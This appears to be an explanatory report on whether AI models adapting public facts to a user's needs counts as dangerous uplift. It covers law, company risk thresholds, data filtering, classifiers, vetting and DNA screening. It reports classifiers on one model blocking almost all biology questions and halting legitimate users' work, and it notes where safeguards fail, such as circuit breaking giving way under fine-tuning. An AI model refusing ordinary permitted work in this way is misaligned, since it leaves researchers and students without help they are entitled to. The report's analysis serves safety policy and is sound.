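The order is a limited precedent for AI because it covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. Officials can't use it to classify what a private person works out in a library. It also concerns what a compilation reveals, and a model's adapted instructions may reveal no secret. For example, the baker's 335 g of flour follows from public facts by simple arithmetic and is useful only because it suits one tin.

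Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *EO 13526*, classified information also does not lose that status automatically when someone discloses "identical or similar information" without permission. Officials may still want to avoid confirming a leak or making it easier to find.

### A talk in North Korea

In 2019, Virgil Griffith, an American cryptocurrency researcher, spoke at a conference in Pyongyang after the State Department had refused him permission to go. Prosecutors charged him with conspiring to break US sanctions, which forbid Americans to provide services to North Korea without a licence. His lawyers argued that he had given a general talk based on public information, and that both the sanctions law and the First Amendment, which protects free speech, allowed it.

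American sanctions law exempts information, but the Treasury's regulations limit the exemption to material "fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction, and they exclude business consulting. The exemption therefore generally doesn't cover advice written for a particular customer, even if every sentence in it is based on a printed book that would itself qualify. Of all the older rules, this one comes closest to separating static information from adaptation.

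The judge refused to dismiss the charge in January 2021. Griffith pleaded guilty that September, so no jury decided whether a talk made up of public facts was a service. He was sentenced to 63 months in prison, which the court later shortened. Beyond the talk itself, prosecutors said that he had answered specific questions from an audience that included people he believed worked for the North Korean government, and that he had pursued plans to move cryptocurrency between the two Koreas. The case shows that arguing the information was all public is a risky defence, but not that it always fails.

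### What California leaves out

The new AI laws give public information more weight than the export rules do. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents. Catastrophic risks include a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries by giving "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

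Although the definition's main rule is about assistance, its exception is about information. The exception leaves out risk from information in a model's output if that information is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model of this kind.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 had no such exception. Its test was whether a developer's activities were a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. New York later rewrote the act to follow California's closely, including its definition of catastrophic risk, and the new version takes effect in January 2027. Both states therefore face the question of whether advice for one user can be "substantially similar" to facts scattered over many pages.

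One possible reading compares the facts one at a time, so that an answer falls under the exception if each fact in it is public somewhere. Another compares the whole answer with what a person could find already written. They give different results for the baker with the small tin, weak flour and cool oven:

| What the model does | Comparing each fact | Comparing the whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the published recipe | Exempt | Exempt |
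| Scales the quantities to the smaller tin | Exempt | Probably exempt, as online calculators do this |
| Changes the water, timing and order of steps to suit the flour and oven as well | Exempt | Not exempt |
| Works out why this baker's loaf was dense | Unclear | Not exempt |

The last row is unclear because the possible causes of dense bread are public, but nobody could have published the cause of this loaf's density before it was baked. Even the reading that favours AI companies may therefore not cover troubleshooting.

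The wording of SB 53's exception gives some support to comparing whole answers, because it refers to the "form" of the information, and three separate pages are not much like one set of instructions. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, did not include this wording. Its test was only whether an ordinary person could reasonably get the information from other "sources". SB 53 also refers to "a source" in the singular, but this is weak evidence, because under California's codes the singular generally includes the plural.

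Each reading causes trouble if a court takes it to the extreme. Experts build much of their advice from published facts, so comparing facts one at a time could exempt much of the "expert-level assistance" that the law is meant to cover. Models write almost every answer afresh, so strictly comparing whole answers could leave nothing exempt. A sensible court would probably ask how much work remains for someone with only the public source. Multiplying by 0.67 takes very little work, while noticing that the flour, the oven and the timing affect one another takes more, especially for a beginner.

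No published ruling appears to have settled this. SB 53 doesn't prohibit any answer a model might give, so the exception only affects which risks a company must assess, disclose and report.

### What the companies' thresholds ask

AI companies set their own thresholds for when a model needs stronger safeguards. The best known are Anthropic's CB-1, the High level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, and the first uplift level in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. Amazon has a similar threshold.

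| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model would do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Significantly help them make or obtain, and then use, a weapon that could cause a catastrophe |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Give meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, that enables them to create a known threat |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | People with low to medium resources | Give uplift that adds to the expected harm on a severe scale |
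| Amazon | People who are not specialists | Give expert-level interactive instruction, beyond what public tools offer, that lets them reliably make and use a weapon |

All four thresholds concern assistance. None requires the model to reveal a secret fact, so a model could cross any of them by fitting public facts to a user's situation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, states this focus on assistance most directly. The company studies whether the model can assist people "through the long, multi-step tasks" involved, rather than concentrating on single questions and answers. Its higher threshold, CB-2, concerns whether a model can stand in for scarce human experts, which depends even less on what information the model gives out.

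These thresholds use public information as a baseline rather than exempting it. Suppose 20% of bakers can make a good loaf from public web pages and 50% can do so with a model. A company that uses the web as its baseline would count the 30-percentage-point increase, while a law that exempted every public fact could count none of it, because everything the model told the bakers was already on a web page.

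This threshold is hard to test. Anthropic decided to treat Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 partly because the model gave "specific, actionable information" that would save even experts time. It also cited the model's skill at combining knowledge from different fields. Both may help a user, but neither directly shows that a person with a basic technical background could finish the work. Anthropic acknowledged that it was hard to say with full confidence whether the model had reached the threshold.

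Gupta and colleagues at Amazon tried to measure whether the model gave guidance that people could act on, "rather than merely conveying passive information". They counted a conversation as instruction if at least one of the model's replies contained both a word typical of instructions, such as "procedure" or "steps", and a scientific term, such as "gram" or "liter". In every domain, at least 96% of the assisted plans involved such a conversation, above the test's threshold of 70%.

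That test was meant to detect adaptation, but it only detects whether text is technical and instructional, as many static documents are. A recipe that begins "Steps: weigh out each gram of flour carefully" would pass, though it could be copied word for word from an old cookery book. To detect adaptation, the test would have to check whether the reply used something the user said about their own situation, and whether the advice would differ for someone else.

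### The free-speech objection

Some people object to any legal limit on help that consists of lawful public facts. They argue that if three web pages are legal to publish and read, it should be legal to tell someone what they mean together. The US Supreme Court held in *Smith v. Daily Mail* in 1979 that the government generally can't punish the publication of true, lawfully obtained information without a need "of the highest order". A limit on tailored help would also mostly affect students, teachers and others with harmless aims, since very few users want to hurt anyone.

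In 1979, at the government's request, a judge temporarily barred *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that its author said he had pieced together from unclassified sources. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar material, so the case left no ruling from a higher court. It also showed how hard it is to suppress a combination of facts that other people can put together themselves.

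Courts have been more willing to accept limits on teaching particular people. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* in 2010, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving expert advice to designated terrorist groups, even when the advice was about settling disputes peacefully. The teachers wanted to explain mostly international law, which anyone can read. The Court said the ban covered passing on a specific skill or specialised knowledge, but not general knowledge. People could still speak and write about the groups independently.

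This is a strong answer to the claim that help made from public facts must be as free as the facts. But the teachers in that case knew whom they were teaching. Knowledge also matters in a federal law on instructions for making explosives and other destructive weapons. Someone who shares such instructions with the world commits a crime only if they intend them to be used for violence, while someone who teaches a particular person also commits a crime if they know that person plans violence. Similarly, in *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), a federal appeals court read the arms-export rules narrowly to avoid a conflict with free speech. If information had both peaceful and military uses, the exporter broke the rules only if they knew, or had reason to know, that the recipient intended a forbidden use.

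A language model only partly fits each category. It answers one person about that person's problem, as a teacher does, but its developer usually knows as little about the user as a publisher knows about a reader. Classifying it is harder when a user announces a violent plan, because an automatic filter may flag the message before any employee has read it, and the law is unclear about whether the company then "knows" of the plan. The law is also unsettled on whether a model's output counts as speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a chatbot, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the output was speech, but let the company argue that its users had a right to receive it.

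The First Amendment limits governments, not private companies, so Anthropic or OpenAI may refuse any question they like. A law ordering them to refuse would be much easier to challenge than SB 53, which mainly requires them to disclose what they do. Companies could still object to having to publish their views about risk, but courts have often let governments require factual disclosures from businesses.

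## Which safeguards work if the help lies in fitting the facts?

Dangerous help is easiest for a company to recognise and refuse when the danger lies in a particular fact, such as a recipe that nobody should have. A safeguard that only blocks particular facts may miss the danger when a model fits public facts to one person's equipment. Companies and regulators can also act on the conversation, the person asking, or the materials that person needs.

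### Leaving texts out of training

A developer can remove dangerous material from the text a model learns from. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Their strict filter removed every document containing at least two words from a list of biological terms, about one document in twelve. A gentler version had a small AI model recheck some of these documents and keep the ones it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

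The researchers then asked the models about biology that is harmless in itself but close to dangerous work. The filtered models did no better than chance when they couldn't compare the possible answers side by side. They showed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects, and they withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the missing knowledge, more than ten times what earlier methods had withstood.

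But the filtered models could still use information that somebody gave them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the summaries of biology papers, and tested the models with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when given the summary. A model connected to a search engine could find such texts itself, so filtering protects least where the facts are already public.

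In a footnote, O'Brien and colleagues say they expect such a model to offer limited uplift, because a person could use the search engine directly. Like the sceptics' original argument, this reasoning addresses finding the text but not fitting it to the reader's situation.

The experiment doesn't show that filtered models are good at fitting facts to a situation, because each answer was in the summary and the models only had to read it. A model trained without information about yeast could copy "leave to rise for an hour" from a web page, but it might fail to account for the temperature of the kitchen. Filtering could therefore also make models worse at fitting, by removing background knowledge they need to do it well. Testing this would require questions whose answers depend on the user's circumstances as well as on the text.

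When the information was supplied to the model, the team had more success with "circuit breaking", which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of a dangerous subject. Models trained this way often failed to answer even when they had been given the answer. Circuit breaking was much less durable than filtering once someone modified the model, and no combination of defences withstood every attack the researchers tried.

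### Moonshot's missing hacking lessons

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried removing material about cyberattacks from the training of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model had become better at hacking as its training grew, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security exercises among the model's practice tasks. The company removed both and kept the ordinary programming material.

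Moonshot tested the released model against a version trained without the cuts, measuring how well each could exploit real software flaws. The uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model 81.0%. The cuts doubled the failure rate, but the released model is still very good at this. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, solved only 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The cuts reduced the improvement over K3 from about 57 percentage points to about 48, or by roughly a sixth.

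The design of the test probably explains some of this. Each task gave the model a program's source code and a short hint, so the model had to work out an attack on that program rather than recall one. This is mostly adaptation, and general programming skill helps a lot with it. Moonshot couldn't have removed that skill without ruining the model for programmers, who are among its main customers.

Moonshot AI also started from a trained model. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3, so it probably kept whatever hacking knowledge K3 had. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models from scratch. They also suspect that filtering works best on precise knowledge found in only a few documents, but much of what a hacker needs to know is ordinary computing.

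### Ordinary questions

Adaptation is hard to police because nearly everyone who works in a laboratory needs it. Researchers routinely ask how to run a procedure at a smaller scale, what to use when a supplier has run out, and why an attempt failed. Most of these questions don't show what the work is for.

Knowing the purpose of the work doesn't always help either. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that making a live vaccine means growing the germ the vaccine is supposed to stop. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. A list of forbidden words would stop both projects but miss a dangerous question that contained only everyday words.

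### Reading the whole exchange

Companies use classifiers, smaller AI systems that check what users ask and what the model answers. A classifier that reads the whole exchange can judge an answer by what it would help the user do.

Suppose a baking contest forbids outside help with an entry, and a chatbot's owner wants to enforce this without turning away other bakers. The reply "add 20 grams of water and wait another half hour" is harmless to most people. A classifier can't determine from this sentence alone whether it breaks the rule, and adding the user's latest question, "is it ready yet?", doesn't help. A classifier that reads the whole conversation may find that an hour earlier the user described a loaf for Saturday's contest.

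Adaptation gives such a classifier more information than a request for a fact does, because a model can't fit a procedure to equipment that the user hasn't described. The more closely the help fits, the more the conversation usually reveals about the work, though it may still reveal nothing about the motive. For example, a baker can describe the flour, the tin and the oven without mentioning that they are baking for a contest.

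Anthropic trains its biology classifiers on examples it produces from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what to allow and what to block. If a classifier makes too many mistakes, the company can rewrite the rules and retrain it. When the classifier detects a restricted request to Claude Fable 5, or a harmful answer from it, the system sends the request to an older model, Opus 5, in what Anthropic calls a fallback. The company also blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, as a safety margin.

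Falling back to an older model limits dangerous help only to the extent that the older model is worse at giving it. Opus 5 scored only four points below Mythos 5 on the Virology Capabilities Test, though the gap may be wider on long projects. The wider the gap, the more help a legitimate biologist loses when the classifier flags a request by mistake.

False alarms are common because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose that 10 of every million biology conversations are dangerous, and a classifier catches 9 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It will interrupt about 10,000 harmless conversations, or roughly 1,100 for every dangerous one it catches. Even if the false alarms were cut by 85% and the classifier still caught all 9, there would be about 170 false alarms for every dangerous conversation caught.

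Classifiers also use computing power. Anthropic's first published version of these "constitutional classifiers", in early 2025, checked questions and answers separately. It added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026 the company described a system that judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it. The system runs a quick check on every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. This reduced the extra computing to about 1%.

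A company can also train the model itself to withhold some kinds of help, as Amazon did before its repeat test. The model must still distinguish dangerous requests from ordinary ones.

### What the restrictions cost biologists

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers blocked almost all questions about biology. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that the blocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task. The founder of a company that routes users' requests to different models told Axios that its users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of these interruptions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

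*Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post by an anonymous biologist in a newsletter that June, is the most detailed complaint. The biologist warned that if every new model had Fable 5's restrictions, people couldn't ask about their own health or their undergraduate coursework. Even a history of interest in biology might lead a model to refuse everything.

The biologist's main argument in the post is that all technology can do harm as well as good, so "the burden of proof lies rightfully upon the claimant" who wants unusual restrictions. Anthropic can't meet that burden in public with its tests for biological risk, because outsiders can't see the questions, the answers or the marking. The biologist looked instead at a biology test that Anthropic had made available, and reported finding several errors within an hour. One question asked which human organ some data came from,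 although the genes were from a mouse.

The complaint about secrecy is strong. Other critics of Anthropic's risk assessments have also asked for an independent check, and an outside body could do one without publishing anything dangerous. The errors in the public test, such as a careless question about mouse genes, are weaker evidence. They are a reason to inspect the secret tests, but they don't show that the company is wrong about weapons.

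The biologist also argued that AI is improving gradually, and that slow experiments hold biology back more than a shortage of intelligence does. If so, the danger should also grow slowly, leaving time to respond to evidence. The eight-week laboratory trial gives this argument some support. But the argument also weakens the case for unrestricted access, because if experiments are the main constraint, blocking a model's advice delays medical research less than the biologist fears.

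Anthropic answered its critics on 7 August. It said it had known the restrictions would frustrate legitimate users, but had judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. The alternative was to hold Fable 5 back from everyone for weeks or months while it refined the classifiers. It had since rewritten the rules with advice from internal and external experts, and in its tests the new classifier caused about 85% fewer biology fallbacks.

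This mostly resolves the complaint about health questions and coursework, but it does much less for working scientists. Anthropic said that Fable 5 would still pass requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to an older model, and so "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". People with everyday questions probably lost little when the older model answered them, but the researchers who could gain most from the better model still couldn't use it for this work.

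Nobody appears to have measured how much research the restrictions have delayed, though the company can count its false alarms. A fair estimate would require comparing scientists using Fable 5 with scientists using the fallback model, much as an uplift trial compares people using a model with people using the internet.

The classifiers for cybersecurity now distinguish more finely between tasks. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September model is allowed to look for flaws in software but not to write programs that exploit them, and users of its coding tool should see about 60% fewer interruptions. The distinction works because finding a flaw and exploiting it are different tasks, even though both involve the same facts. Tasks in biology often can't be separated this way, as the vaccine example shows.

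### Checking the user

If a company can't tell from a conversation what the help is for, it can try to establish who the user is. Anthropic does this for Mythos, the version of its model with looser safeguards. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for security professionals, who apply for the one that suits their work. Anthropic also worked with the US government to develop a separate programme for the life sciences, which at first admitted only American organisations to Mythos 5.1.

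OpenAI has similar schemes. In *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, it asks organisations about themselves and what they intend to do. For its special access programme, it also considers an institution's biosafety and security controls. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that the standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

Vetting can also make classifiers more accurate. Suppose that 9,000 of the 10,000 false alarms in the earlier example came from professional biologists. If they all move to a vetted programme, the ordinary classifier interrupts only 1,000 harmless conversations, with its rules as strict as before. O'Brien and colleagues suggest another combination, in which a company filters sensitive facts out of a model's training data and lets only trusted users connect the model to a database that contains those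 facts.

A respectable biologist may pass vetting and still be dangerous, as the anthrax letters suggest. Chan and colleagues warn that insiders can get past verification and monitoring, which makes safeguards on the model less effective against them. A programme that vets its users therefore still needs some monitoring.

Vetting also favours people at established institutions. A student, an independent researcher or a small laboratory in a poor country may have an equally good reason to ask but find it much harder to prove. They may also need the help more, because they have fewer colleagues to ask.

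### Screening DNA orders

Someone following a model's advice still needs materials. Scientists often order synthetic DNA from a company that builds it to their specification. The company can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who is buying. Chan and colleagues call synthesis a critical control point because it turns a design on a computer into a physical molecule. If the company refuses an order, the customer doesn't get that DNA, however well a model has fitted the procedure to their laboratory. Screening works equally well against someone who learned everything from books, so its value doesn't depend on settling the disagreement about uplift.

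In the wedding cake example, with ten steps and one try at each, a model's help raised a beginner's chance of finishing from 2.8% to 10.7%, an increase of 7.9 percentage points. Suppose the beginner must also place an order with a supplier who refuses nine in ten such orders. The chances fall to 0.28% without the model and 1.07% with it, so the model adds only 0.8 points. It still makes success nearly four times as likely, but far fewer people succeed. The calculation assumes that every supplier screens equally well.

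In practice, DNA screening has gaps. Chan and colleagues note that companies have relied heavily on checking for similarity to known threats, which will need to change as AI produces more unfamiliar designs. Some laboratories can also make DNA on their own machines. Gounder finds gaps in both DNA screening and the federal rules on risky research, and notes that Anthropic blocked its five cases voluntarily.

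Screening also matters more as other material barriers fall. Anthropic has argued that cheaper DNA, standard kits and easily available equipment have made materials less of an obstacle. Kits help a novice much as a model does, because someone else has already solved some of the practical problems.

This protection applies only to certain kinds of biology. It doesn't stop a person who already has the material, and it can't stop a cyberattack, which doesn't depend on a delivery that a supplier could refuse. The nearest equivalent in computing is to fix security flaws before attackers can use them.

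### Models that anyone can download

Classifiers and access checks work because the model stays on the company's computers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the files that contain what it has learned, so that other people can run and change it. As AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) explains, the developer is then less able to restrict access, monitor use or update the safeguards.

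| Safeguard | What it acts on | Does it still work after the weights are public? |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Facts | Partly, because others can supply the facts or retrain the model |
| Classifiers on the exchange | Facts and adaptation | Only where whoever runs the model keeps them |
| Access checks | The user | No |
| Screening DNA orders | Materials | Yes |

Open weights therefore most weaken the safeguards that act on adaptation or on the user. Moonshot filtered its training data because it could not rely on controlling the model later. AsiaOne reported that the company did not want its open models to advance "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The filtering also lowered the model's score on the same test to below the 85.7% scored by DeepSeek's rival open model, which it would otherwise have beaten.

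That argument compares a new model with a baseline that includes existing AI, and all such baselines share a weakness. If each company releases a model slightly weaker than the best one available, no release exceeds the best, but the models that anyone can download keep improving.

The anonymous biologist thought Chinese models made restrictions nearly pointless, because the restrictions would delay access to the best abilities by less than a year. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a shorter estimate from the UK AI Security Institute, which put open models four to seven months behind the leading ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. The Institute warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

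Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and treated it as able to help people with basic technical backgrounds make a weapon. If the Institute's gap applies to biology, an open model with similar abilities would appear between October 2026 and January 2027. These dates are rough, because the gap may differ between subjects and a developer may have filtered its model's training data.

A delay of a few months helps if people use it to prepare. DNA suppliers could improve their screening, and governments could close gaps in the rules. Software makers could repair more flaws before attackers use them, as the PHP Foundation tried to do in October. Moonshot argues that open models help with this work because more organisations can use them to inspect old software that seldom gets a security review.
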